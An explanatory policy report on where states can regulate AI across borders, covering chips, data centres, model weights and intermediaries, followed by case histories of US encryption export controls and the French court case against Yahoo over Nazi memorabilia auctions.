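# Finding a Regulable Chokepoint When AI Model Weights, Compute and Users Sit in Different Countries

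## The parts of an AI system and how a state gains power over each

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot reaches its users through a chain of companies. Some design and make chips, others run the data centres that house them, a developer trains the model, and an app or website offers it to users. These companies are often in different countries, so a government that wants to change what the system does, or who may use it, can usually give effective orders to only some of them. Here, a lever is a legal power that a state uses to change what an AI developer, provider or user does, such as a licence requirement, a fine or a blocking order. A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that few parties control and that others cannot easily replace or bypass. States often have levers over parts of the chain that are not chokepoints, and some chokepoints are in countries that have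 little wish to use them.

### From the chip to the user

Large AI models need specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Few firms design these chips, and five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. Chips also have physical properties that help regulators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that big clusters are hard to hide, an owner can deny others access to a machine, and officials can count chips and measure their output. By contrast, anyone who holds data, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it.

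The chips run in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips together require over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. An owner can ship chips elsewhere, but they are useless until another data centre has room for them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists power, cooling, reliability and latency (the delay before a distant machine responds) as the limits on moving compute. Few countries have suitable data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a census of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres). Of these, 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries, and only 24 of those countries had equipment for training models.

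A cloud provider rents out compute over a network and may be based in a different country from its machines. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. It found that American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, while Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% by value. The paper's figures are rough because investment is a proxy for compute, public information on China is thin, and about half of the projects have no identified operator.

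Developers train the models, mostly on hardware they don't own. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, but many more adapt models that others have trained. A developer can relocate, but only slowly, because it has staff, offices and bank accounts.

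The main product of training is a file of numbers, called the weights, that can be moved in an afternoon. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. If the model is closed-weight, people can use it only through the developer or a licensed host. If it is open-weight, anyone can download the file, and nobody knows how many copies then exist or where they are.

The public usually reaches a model through a host, which runs the model and answers requests, and often through an app store, a payment firm and a network operator as well. These third parties, through which a provider reaches its users, are called intermediaries. A country may have only a few large ones, and they tend to have local business to protect. Users are by far the largest group in the chain, and they can often make themselves appear to be in another country.

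### Training a model and running it

Developers train each version of a model once and then run it, perhaps billions of times. Running the model is called inference. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but models produce so many answers that most AI compute goes to inference, as Sastry and colleagues explain. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its own workload. The important difference for a regulator is location, because a large training run occupies an identifiable cluster for a long time, while inference can move to another country as soon as someone copies the weights to a data centre there.

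Much of the law focuses on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that neither threshold imposes duties on inference, although a model can gain ability while it runs, by attempting a problem many times or reasoning about it for longer. The paper suggests that an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ when it makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are roughly right, a developer could stay well below a threshold and still sell a model with the abilities that the threshold was meant to cover.

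Governments could instead try to regulate models when they are run. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But Ansari assumes a large commercial provider that cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state, and someone who retrains an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. When someone runs the model on their own hardware, there is no provider for the state to instruct.

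### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its powers to judge disputes and to enforce (Kamminga 2020, *Extraterritoriality*). A state needs a sufficient connection to something to make rules about it. Three kinds of connection matter most for AI.

Territory is the least contested basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate the data centres, companies and users within its borders. It may also use access to its market to influence behaviour abroad, as the European Union did when it required American technology companies to follow its data protection rules if they wanted to serve Europe. *International jurisdiction law* (Ryngaert) describes this as using a territorial hook to regulate a business that is mostly somewhere else.

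Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and companies when they act abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in another country therefore gives the United States a legal claim there, even if the host government objects, which is why the findings of Richardson and colleagues matter. The United States extends this principle in its sanctions rules, which also bind foreign subsidiaries that American parents control. Other governments have protested, but Ryngaert notes that the United States has not given up the practice.

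The effects principle lets a state claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A US court stated it in 1945 in a case against the Aluminum Company of America, and European authorities have since relied on it in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. There is no universal agreement on its exact limits. States can also invoke threats to their security, a basis with even vaguer limits.

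None of these connections ranks above the others, so the state where a data centre stands, the state where its operator has its headquarters and the state where its users live can all have a valid claim over it at once. Which state prevails depends largely on its power to enforce its rules by seizing assets, arresting people or giving orders to firms within its territory. International law limits the power to enforce laws much more strictly than the power to make them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about whether Turkey could try a French national after a fatal collision on the high seas, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide discretion over how far their laws extend. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. A parliament can therefore pass a law that binds every AI developer in the world, but its inspectors cannot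 enforce that law in another country unless that country agrees.

A government can get around this by asking another government for help, or by ordering a company that does business on its territory to hand over data from a server abroad. Ryngaert considers the legality of such orders unsettled. Foreign governments can also resist. In 1982 the United States tried to stop non-American firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it legislated against foreign companies that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Affected states protested and passed blocking statutes, laws meant to counter the American measures on their own territory, and Kamminga records that the United States eventually suspended enforcement.

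### Exports, reexports and licences

Unlike most regulation, export controls follow an item from owner to owner. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods and technology with both civil and military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to everything in the United States and to every item of American origin wherever it is. They also cover foreign products that are made with certain American technology or contain enough controlled American parts. Those parts must usually make up more than 25% of the product's value, or more than 10% for the most restricted destinations, but for some items any amount is enough.

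An item can fall under the regulations without needing a licence, which is the government's permission for a transaction. A seller needs one only where the rules require it for that item, destination, buyer or use. Sending an item out of the United States, whether by ship or over the internet, is an export. Sending it on from one foreign country to another is a reexport, which the United States also claims the power to regulate. A change of user or purpose within one foreign country is a transfer and may also need a licence.

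A deemed export is unusual because it crosses no border. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not the compiled version that a machine runs.

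This scheme fits open-weight models and remotely rented chips badly. The regulations generally exclude published software, which makes them hard to use against open-weight models. A customer who rents a chip over a network never receives it, a gap that BIS addressed in November 2026 with a licence rule that depends partly on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

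### Four countries and one model

A hypothetical example shows how these powers are divided among countries. A developer headquartered in country A rents chips in a data centre in country B. The company that designed the chips is in country C, and the developer's users live in country D. For now, the model's weights are closed.

| State | Whom it can order | What it can order | Where its power runs out |
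| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The developer and its staff | Change or withdraw the model, guard the weights, refuse certain customers | Copies of the weights already abroad |
| B | The data centre's operator | Identify customers, cut one off, surrender the chips | The developer can rent in another country and take the weights along |
| C | The chip designer | Stop sales, or sell only to buyers who accept conditions on resale and use | Chips already in B, unless B helps or the operator wants more of them |
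| D | Network operators, app stores, payment firms, users, any local office of the developer | Block the service, remove the app, stop payments, fine the local office | The developer itself, if it has no people or property in D |

Country A has the most direct control over the model and can use it against people in the other three countries. The United States was in A's position in June 2026, when an order cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models. If D is a large market, the developer may obey it to keep doing business there, even though D appears to have the least power. Ownership can also change the powers shown in the table. If a company from C operates the data centre, C can instruct that company directly instead of relying on the operator's need for new chips.

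Publishing the weights changes much more. A can punish the developer but cannot recall the file. B becomes one of many places where the model could run, and users in D can run it themselves or find a host in a fifth country. C keeps some influence over anyone who needs many chips, but very little over someone with one good computer.

### Five tests for a lever

The legal power to give an order is weak evidence that the order will work. Five tests help judge whether it will, and the same lever can do well on one and badly on another.

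These controls differ in how many parties must obey. Country C may need only one chip designer to comply. Country D needs every network operator to carry out a blocking order, and a ban on use requires the cooperation of everyone with a phone.

A state can detect a breach more easily when it involves a large cluster of chips than when it involves a copied file. A cluster of thousands of chips draws enough power to be noticed, while the copy leaves no trace that an outsider could find. But even a visible data centre reveals little about what its chips are computing. Reporting software on the chips might fill that gap, but Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the verifying and how anyone would keep the information secure.

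A state's power also depends on how easily the target can find a replacement. If B expels the developer, this depends on how much spare capacity other countries have that month. A state's use of its power can also change how easy replacement is. Sastry and colleagues report the worry that American chip controls push China to build its own supply faster, and the reply that China was already trying to do so long before the controls of October 2022.

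A state's controls can harm people who have done nothing wrong. If B shuts down the whole data centre, its other customers lose service along with the developer, and a nationality rule in A restricts harmless researchers as well as spies. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from any controls, partly for reasons like these.

Regulation has to survive both politics and the courts. Bernabei and colleagues think the main constraint on regulating compute is political rather than technical, and they cite France's AI Commission, which complained that the 2023 US executive order would reinforce American dominance. Courts are harder to predict. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone, and Apple fought the demand. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a judge could hear the dispute, so nobody found out whether the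 government could have forced Apple to comply.

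## US export controls on encryption software, from the 1970s to 2000

Encryption software is the closest precedent for model weights, because both are files that worry governments and that anyone can copy once they are published. Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, which in practice is a long number. Until the 1970s, mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies used it. Then businesses began to need it, and in 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed and the National Security Agency (NSA) had modified.

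The US government wanted American companies to protect their data, but it also wanted the NSA to keep reading foreign messages. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes export controls as a central part of national policy that brought these two needs into conflict. For about twenty years, the compromise was to let Americans use any encryption at home but restrict what they could export.

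### From the munitions list to the Commerce Department

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. Vendors of strong encryption generally needed a separate licence for each transaction. From 1992 the government gave faster approval to mass-market software with keys of 40 bits or shorter, and this became the usual limit for programs American companies sold to the public abroad.

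In December 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration (the predecessor of BIS) put it under the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations exempted other software if it was publicly available, came out of basic research, was already on sale abroad or contained little American material, but none of these exemptions applied to encryption. Posting an encryption program on a website counted as an export unless the person who posted it took precautions against foreign downloads.

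Printed encryption source code was exempt from the export controls. A professor could mail a book of it to Berlin without a licence but needed one to send the same text on a floppy disk. Officials knew this was awkward and reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could easily read.

### What a limit on key length does

If a cipher has no weakness to exploit, an attacker has to try keys until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible values.

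In the summer of 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, showed how quickly a 56-bit DES key could be found. It connected about 1,500 custom chips to an ordinary personal computer and entered a public contest to break a message encrypted with DES. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine tested an average of 88.8 billion keys a second and found the right key in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, because it had tested only 24.8% of the possible keys. The table applies the same speed to other key lengths.

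| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them | Average time to find the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

The 40-bit key limit left almost no protection against an organisation with specialised hardware, though it would still stop a casual eavesdropper. Trying every 128-bit key would take billions of times the age of the universe, and adding a thousand more machines would not help much.

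The project cost EFF less than $250,000, and fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time. Earlier that year, a senior Justice Department official had told the Senate that breaking one 56-bit message took 14,000 computers over four months, and that the FBI obviously lacked such resources. Those were ordinary computers lent by their owners over the internet, so the figure was a poor guide to what a government could do with purpose-built chips.

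### Lotus Notes and the bargain over keys

Vendors could sometimes negotiate permission to export stronger encryption. The government preferred key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the user's key and gives it to the authorities on a lawful request. Officials later spoke of key recovery, a broader term for any arrangement that lets someone other than the sender and recipient read the message.

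Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, made an unusual deal of this kind for Notes, its program for email and shared documents. Foreign customers had lost confidence in 40-bit keys, and Lotus saw little chance that the law would change. In January 1996 it released an international edition with 64-bit keys. Each time the program created a key for confidential data, it encrypted 24 of the 64 bits so that only the US government could read them, and attached the result to the data. The government then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else who intercepted the message had to search for all 64. At the speed of EFF's machine, the government's search would take 12 seconds and the full search 6.6 years.

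Lotus presented the scheme as an alternative to key escrow because nobody held a complete copy of the key. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, explained the decision: "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution." IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) summarises the Wall Street Journal report that quoted him. North American customers got the full 64 bits without giving the government access to part of the key.

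The Commerce Department made a more general offer at the end of 1996. For two years, vendors could export 56-bit products if they committed to building key recovery into later ones. EFF, which campaigned against the controls, described the policy as a refusal to license any secure product without key recovery. The policy also hurt vendors who had made no such commitment. In 1998 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that every American encryption product had a back door. Not every product had one, but the example of Notes made the claim easy to believe.

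### PGP and the printed book

The government could bargain with Lotus because Lotus needed permission to sell its products abroad. It had less leverage over Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer who did not need export revenue. In June 1991 Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with 128-bit keys. Other people put it on the internet, and it was soon in use outside the United States.

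For about three years, federal investigators examined whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then PGP had users around the world, and a conviction would not have removed the program from their computers.

PGP's supporters used the exemption for printed material to get the program abroad without any American exporting software. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. When a later version came out in 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code and assembled an international edition from it.

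EFF also published the design of its DES-cracking machine only in a printed book, *Cracking DES*, because putting the contents online might have been a crime. Foreign readers could order the book by post. Zimmermann supplied the software for printing and scanning the code. EFF worried that the export rules might prevent it from letting foreign researchers use the machine over the internet, but those researchers were free to build their own from the book.

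The law did affect individuals. An investigation lasting several years is a punishment of sorts even if it ends without charges, and other academics said in court filings that they had held back publications for fear of breaking the rules. The threat deterred people who could be linked to a piece of code and had something to lose, but it could not stop copies of the code from circulating.

### Bernstein and Junger

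Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Snuffle was partly a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool for checking data, and Bernstein wanted to show that anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption system. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, officials said he needed one for the code, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

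A federal trial court ruled for Bernstein under the State Department's rules and again under the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) treats source code as expression, which cryptographers use much as mathematicians use equations. A requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts very rarely accept. The panel rejected this one because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, the President had no deadline for deciding cases that officials referred to him, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

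The majority emphasised that its holding was narrow. It did not say that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on compiled code. This limit would matter for model weights, which people run but can't read in any ordinary sense. The majority also did not rule out every control on encryption, and a licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review might have survived.

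Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought the majority had misunderstood what most people do with encryption source code. In his view, a few academics read it to learn about cryptography, but nearly everyone else wants it to scramble their messages. He concluded that exporting code is usually more like supplying a device than making a speech, and that Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to him. His description of how people use encryption seems fair, but it doesn't address the worry that the rules also silenced the few who wanted to discuss the code, and the government had offered no evidence that such discussion was rare.

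In September 1999, less than five months after the panel issued its opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government changed the regulations before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court then dismissed the appeal and sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he never won another ruling against the export rules.

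Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on a course website, brought a similar case and got a more durable result. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs fell under the controls. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled software. The trial court ruled for the government because it considered the code more functional than expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

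Free-speech protection did not guarantee that Junger could publish. The Sixth Circuit said that national security can outweigh free speech, and that judges should consider what code does when they review a restriction. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the amended regulations, without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

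No lasting court decision struck down the encryption controls, contrary to common belief. Junger set a precedent that source code is speech, but the decision that held the licensing rules unconstitutional was withdrawn before it could become precedent. The litigation probably added to the pressure for reform, which also came from industry lobbying and foreign competition.

### What foreign companies were selling

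If the government had needed to prove that its rules reduced a real harm, the supply of foreign encryption would have made that harder. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to count that supply. The team, based mainly at George Washington University, updated a survey that had run since 1993. They posted requests on newsgroups and mailing lists and searched trade publications, buyers' guides and the web.

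"Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations" (1999) found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 offered ciphers that the authors considered strong, such as Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three different keys. The authors judged the products comparable in quality, on average, to American ones.

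These numbers are good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could get strong encryption in 1999, but weaker evidence of how many people used it. A niche product counts the same as a program on millions of computers, and a list of foreign products cannot show how many would have existed without the controls. Hoffman and colleagues proposed adding economic data to study why the market was growing. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research. This is a reason for some caution about the research's emphasis, but little reason to doubt that the products existed.

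Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated an earlier survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, during a later argument about compulsory back doors. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched Wikipedia lists, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had 112, the most of any foreign country, and 44% of the foreign products were free.

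The foreign total was lower than in 1999, and very few of the earlier products were still on the list. Schneier and colleagues think this reflects changes in the internet, which lets one product reach customers everywhere. Both totals are lower bounds, so the difference between them may not mean much. The researchers also judged quality largely from marketing material, which is weak evidence about security.

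Two cases from 2014 suggest that encryption products can easily move between countries. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it, people in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it as three separate projects. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland. A government that puts pressure on such developers may only cause their products to move abroad.

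But Schneier and colleagues concede that American companies make the most widely used products, and that a back-door law would mostly affect people who don't care enough to switch. They offer this as an objection to back doors, since criminals would escape and everyone else would be less safe. A government that wants to read a large volume of ordinary traffic could see it as an advantage.

### Export-grade keys in 2015

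The controls continued to affect the web for fifteen years after they ended. In the 1990s, the protocols that secure web connections included deliberately weak options, called export-grade, so that American companies could sell compliant software abroad. A browser and a server would agree on the strongest option that both supported. After the rules changed, many servers kept the weak options to support old software.

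In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited export-grade encryption. An attacker who could intercept a connection requested an export-grade key, a 512-bit RSA key, from the server. Bugs in many browsers made them accept this key even though they had requested a strong one. RSA key lengths are not comparable with those in the table above because RSA is a public-key system, which an attacker breaks by factoring a large number. At 512 bits, this took several hours on commodity hardware.

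Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for vulnerable servers. On 3 March, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA keys, a share that later fell to 6.5%. Among the million most popular domains, the share started at 9.6% and fell only to 8.5%. A week after the announcement, the list of vulnerable popular sites still included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal government's jobs service.

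Logjam, a second attack published that year, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues studied servers that accepted an export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman. This method lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line by using a large prime number, which the export version limited to 512 bits. Most servers used one of a few common primes. After a week of calculations for one of these primes, the team could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute.

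The paper reports that 8.4% of secure sites among the top million domains accepted these keys, and that 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. For all servers with trusted certificates, it gives 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another. The most common prime came with a 2005 version of Apache, a popular web server program. Developers were therefore still distributing software that supported the export-limited keys five years after the government had largely dropped the limit.

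These percentages measure the share of servers that would accept a weak key, not the share of connections that used one. An attacker also had to intercept and alter traffic between the user and the site. Even so, a rule intended to weaken foreigners' encryption had left Americans open to attack when they used US government websites.

### Failure, or several years of success

The case that the controls failed rests on copying and substitution. PGP spread abroad almost immediately, and the government could not recall it. By 1999 buyers could choose from at least 167 strong foreign encryption products. Foreign companies also used the restrictions to win business. The Commerce Department's advisers gave the example of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers provided. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European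 internet banking market.

The argument that export controls worked concerns ordinary users, who use whatever encryption comes with their software. The government had something like a chokepoint over that encryption because a few American companies supplied most of the world's software and all of them needed to export. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls may have discouraged vendors from improving security in general-purpose programs. As late as 2001, the Commerce Department argued that controls could be very effective because "a core group of information security industry leaders" supplied much of the world's cryptography. It added that the countries gaining the technology mostly shared American security concerns.

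That official argument came from the department that ran the controls, but vendors' behaviour supports it. Companies with far more money than Zimmermann complied for years. Lotus gave the government 24 bits of its customers' keys. Browser companies shipped international editions with weak encryption, and the designers of the web's security protocols wrote the American limit into a standard used worldwide.

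The two accounts are mostly about different people. By the early 1990s, the controls had failed to keep strong encryption from a foreign intelligence service or a criminal willing to install PGP, but they probably kept it out of the default settings of mass-market software until near the end of the decade. How much the NSA gained is much harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what it read and many people in the 1990s would not have encrypted their messages anyway.

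The success also depended on conditions the government could not maintain. Vendors complied because exports mattered to them, but each year of compliance made it easier for foreign competitors to win their customers. Once commerce moved online, weak default encryption put American banks and shoppers at risk as well as foreign targets.

### The rules after January 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped using key length as the main limit on exports. After a single technical review, vendors could export retail encryption products of any strength to almost any country. The main exceptions were countries the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Sales of some products to foreign governments still needed a licence.

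The United States has never fully removed encryption from its export regulations. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, in fiscal year 2006 exports to certain government customers outside a licence-free zone based on the European Union still required a licence if they involved high-end network equipment, commercial source code or products with cryptography customised for governments. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has since replaced advance review of many ordinary products with self-classification, in which the company decides which category applies and reports to the government. Embargoes and bans on particular buyers still apply.

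The rules were looser for published source code. From January 2000, anyone could post free encryption source code online after sending the government its web address, without waiting for approval. BIS later removed such code from the regulations, and since 2021 it has required the notification only for non-standard cryptography. The exemption covers only the published code, so a company that builds it into a product for sale must still follow the rules for that product.

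Before 2000, encryption software did not qualify for the general exclusion of published software from export controls. The change that year largely ended this special treatment, and open-weight models now rely on the same exclusion. Objections to the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models again raised the unresolved question of whether code is speech.

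## The French case against Yahoo and the reach of one country's speech law

Governments have used export controls to keep encryption from leaving a country, and they also try to keep information from coming in. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, a California company, to block people in France from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Displaying such objects is an offence in France, but the First Amendment generally protects it in the United States. The lawsuit, usually called *LICRA v. Yahoo*, became a well-known test of whether a country can apply its speech law to a foreign website.

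### The auctions and the lawsuit

In February 2000 Marc Knobel, a researcher in Paris who tracked neo-Nazi groups, searched Yahoo's American auction site for "nazi" and found 800 items, including a replica box of Zyklon-B, the poison gas used at Auschwitz (Le Menestrel, Hunter and de Bettignies, *Internet e-ethics in Confrontation with an Activists' Agenda*, 2001). Two years earlier Knobel had got another American company, AOL, to close Nazi sites by threatening bad publicity (Goldsmith and Wu, *Who Controls the Internet?*, 2006). Yahoo did not give in, and a boycott had no measurable effect on visits to its French site. In April 2000 the International League Against Racism and Anti-Semitism (LICRA) and a union of Jewish students sued in Paris.

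Yahoo had a French subsidiary whose website followed French law. The auctions were on yahoo.com, which was in English and ran on servers in California, but anyone in France could reach it directly or through a link on the French site. Yahoo's lawyer argued that such visitors made a "virtual voyage" to the United States, so no offence took place in France. Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez disagreed, because people in France could see the objects and bid for them. On 22 May he ordered Yahoo to take measures that would "dissuade and make impossible" any access from France to the auctions and to sites that defended Nazism or denied its crimes.

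Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its users were, so it could obey only by removing the material for everyone. The judge appointed three experts to check this claim: François Wallon, Ben Laurie and Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols.

### Locating users in 2000

A website can often infer a user's country from the user's IP address, because access providers assign these addresses from their own stock and the website can look up the provider. The County Court of Paris's *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces the experts' estimate that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users this way. The French association of access providers told the experts that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that did not look French, which left 79.43%. A survey found that these members served 87% of people who went online from home, and 79.43% of 87% is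 69%.

Most of the others used multinational providers or company networks. AOL's French customers, for instance, appeared to be in Virginia. Some people also hid their addresses by using websites that substituted another.

Laurie and Wallon proposed that Yahoo ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, either on arrival or when they searched for "Nazi". Sellers usually put that word in their descriptions because it attracted buyers. The experts thought that the declaration and the address check together would catch almost 90% of French users. That estimate required about two-thirds of the French users the address check missed to answer honestly, and the experts had no data on whether they would.

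Cerf accepted the 70% figure but objected to the declaration. He pointed out that users could lie, that Yahoo would have to question people worldwide because of a French order, and that many users would consider the question an invasion of privacy.

The judge found better evidence in Yahoo's own business, since its auction site already showed advertisements in French to visitors from France. Yahoo was therefore either able to locate many of them or misleading its advertisers. He added that Yahoo could check the delivery address before completing a sale. On 20 November he gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day, about $13,000 according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Yahoo v. La Ligue Contre le racisme et L'antisemitisme*.

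### Why Yahoo changed its rules

Early in 2001 Yahoo banned auctions and classified advertisements for items that could promote groups known mainly for hatred and violence. The ban applied to all yahoo.com users, not only those in France. Yahoo insisted that it had acted for independent reasons. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) summarises a different account by Goldsmith and Wu, in which Yahoo gave in because it found it hard to block only French users and risked losing its assets in France.

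The timing supports Goldsmith and Wu's account, since Yahoo announced the policy between the November order and the date when the penalty would begin. But the penalty would have been only about $4.7 million a year, which Yahoo could afford, and the company was under other pressure. Its rival eBay had restricted Nazi items in February 2000 after complaints from American campaigners. A Yahoo lawyer told Le Menestrel and colleagues that the publicity was damaging a global brand because people "just kept seeing 'Yahoo!-Nazi'". A ban also required little change, since Yahoo already refused to list human organs, drugs, cigarettes and live animals.

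Yahoo's denial was awkward for its lawyers, who were trying to convince an American court that the French order had harmed the company. This makes the denial somewhat more credible, although Yahoo had a good reason not to admit that a foreign judge could change its rules. The order was probably one of several reasons for the rule change.

Yahoo did not comply fully. An American judge later found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins still on sale, and Yahoo's search engine still led to sites that denied the Holocaust. The French associations accepted this as substantial compliance and never asked the Paris court to impose the penalty, but they refused to give up the order in case Yahoo went back to its "old ways".

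### An American case without an answer

In December 2000 Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States. The trial judge agreed in November 2001, on First Amendment grounds. In 2004 a Ninth Circuit panel reversed the decision by two votes to one, because the majority thought the trial court had no jurisdiction over the French associations. Eleven Ninth Circuit judges then reheard the case.

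In *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the lawsuit by six votes to five. Three judges thought the trial court lacked power over the associations. The other eight held that it had this power, but three of them thought the case was premature. The remaining five were ready to decide the dispute.

The judges who considered the case premature did not know whether the Paris court would demand more of Yahoo, or whether any further demands would require it to restrict access for Americans as well as people in France. American law is also unclear on whether the First Amendment protects speech that reaches only people abroad, so an American court might still have enforced the instruction to block French users.

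American courts do not normally collect penalties for foreign governments, regardless of the First Amendment, and the majority thought it extremely unlikely that one would collect the French fine. France could collect only from Yahoo property within reach of French officials, which in practice meant property in France.

### Two theories of law on the internet

Lawyers had been arguing about such cases since the mid-1990s. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, claimed that the internet broke the connection between law and territory. Messages cost the same to send any distance, and an internet address need not correspond to a place. A web page is available everywhere at once, so its effects are no stronger in the country that houses the server than elsewhere. Users also cannot tell when they have crossed a border and come under new rules.

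Johnson and Post therefore concluded that governments would fail to control the flow of data, because there was too much of it and a determined user could appear to be somewhere else. They also thought that no country had a better claim than any other to regulate a website. If Minnesota could apply its gambling law to any site that its residents could open, Singapore and Iraq could apply their own laws to American companies on the same grounds. Johnson and Post proposed that governments treat the internet as a separate place and largely let its users make the rules.

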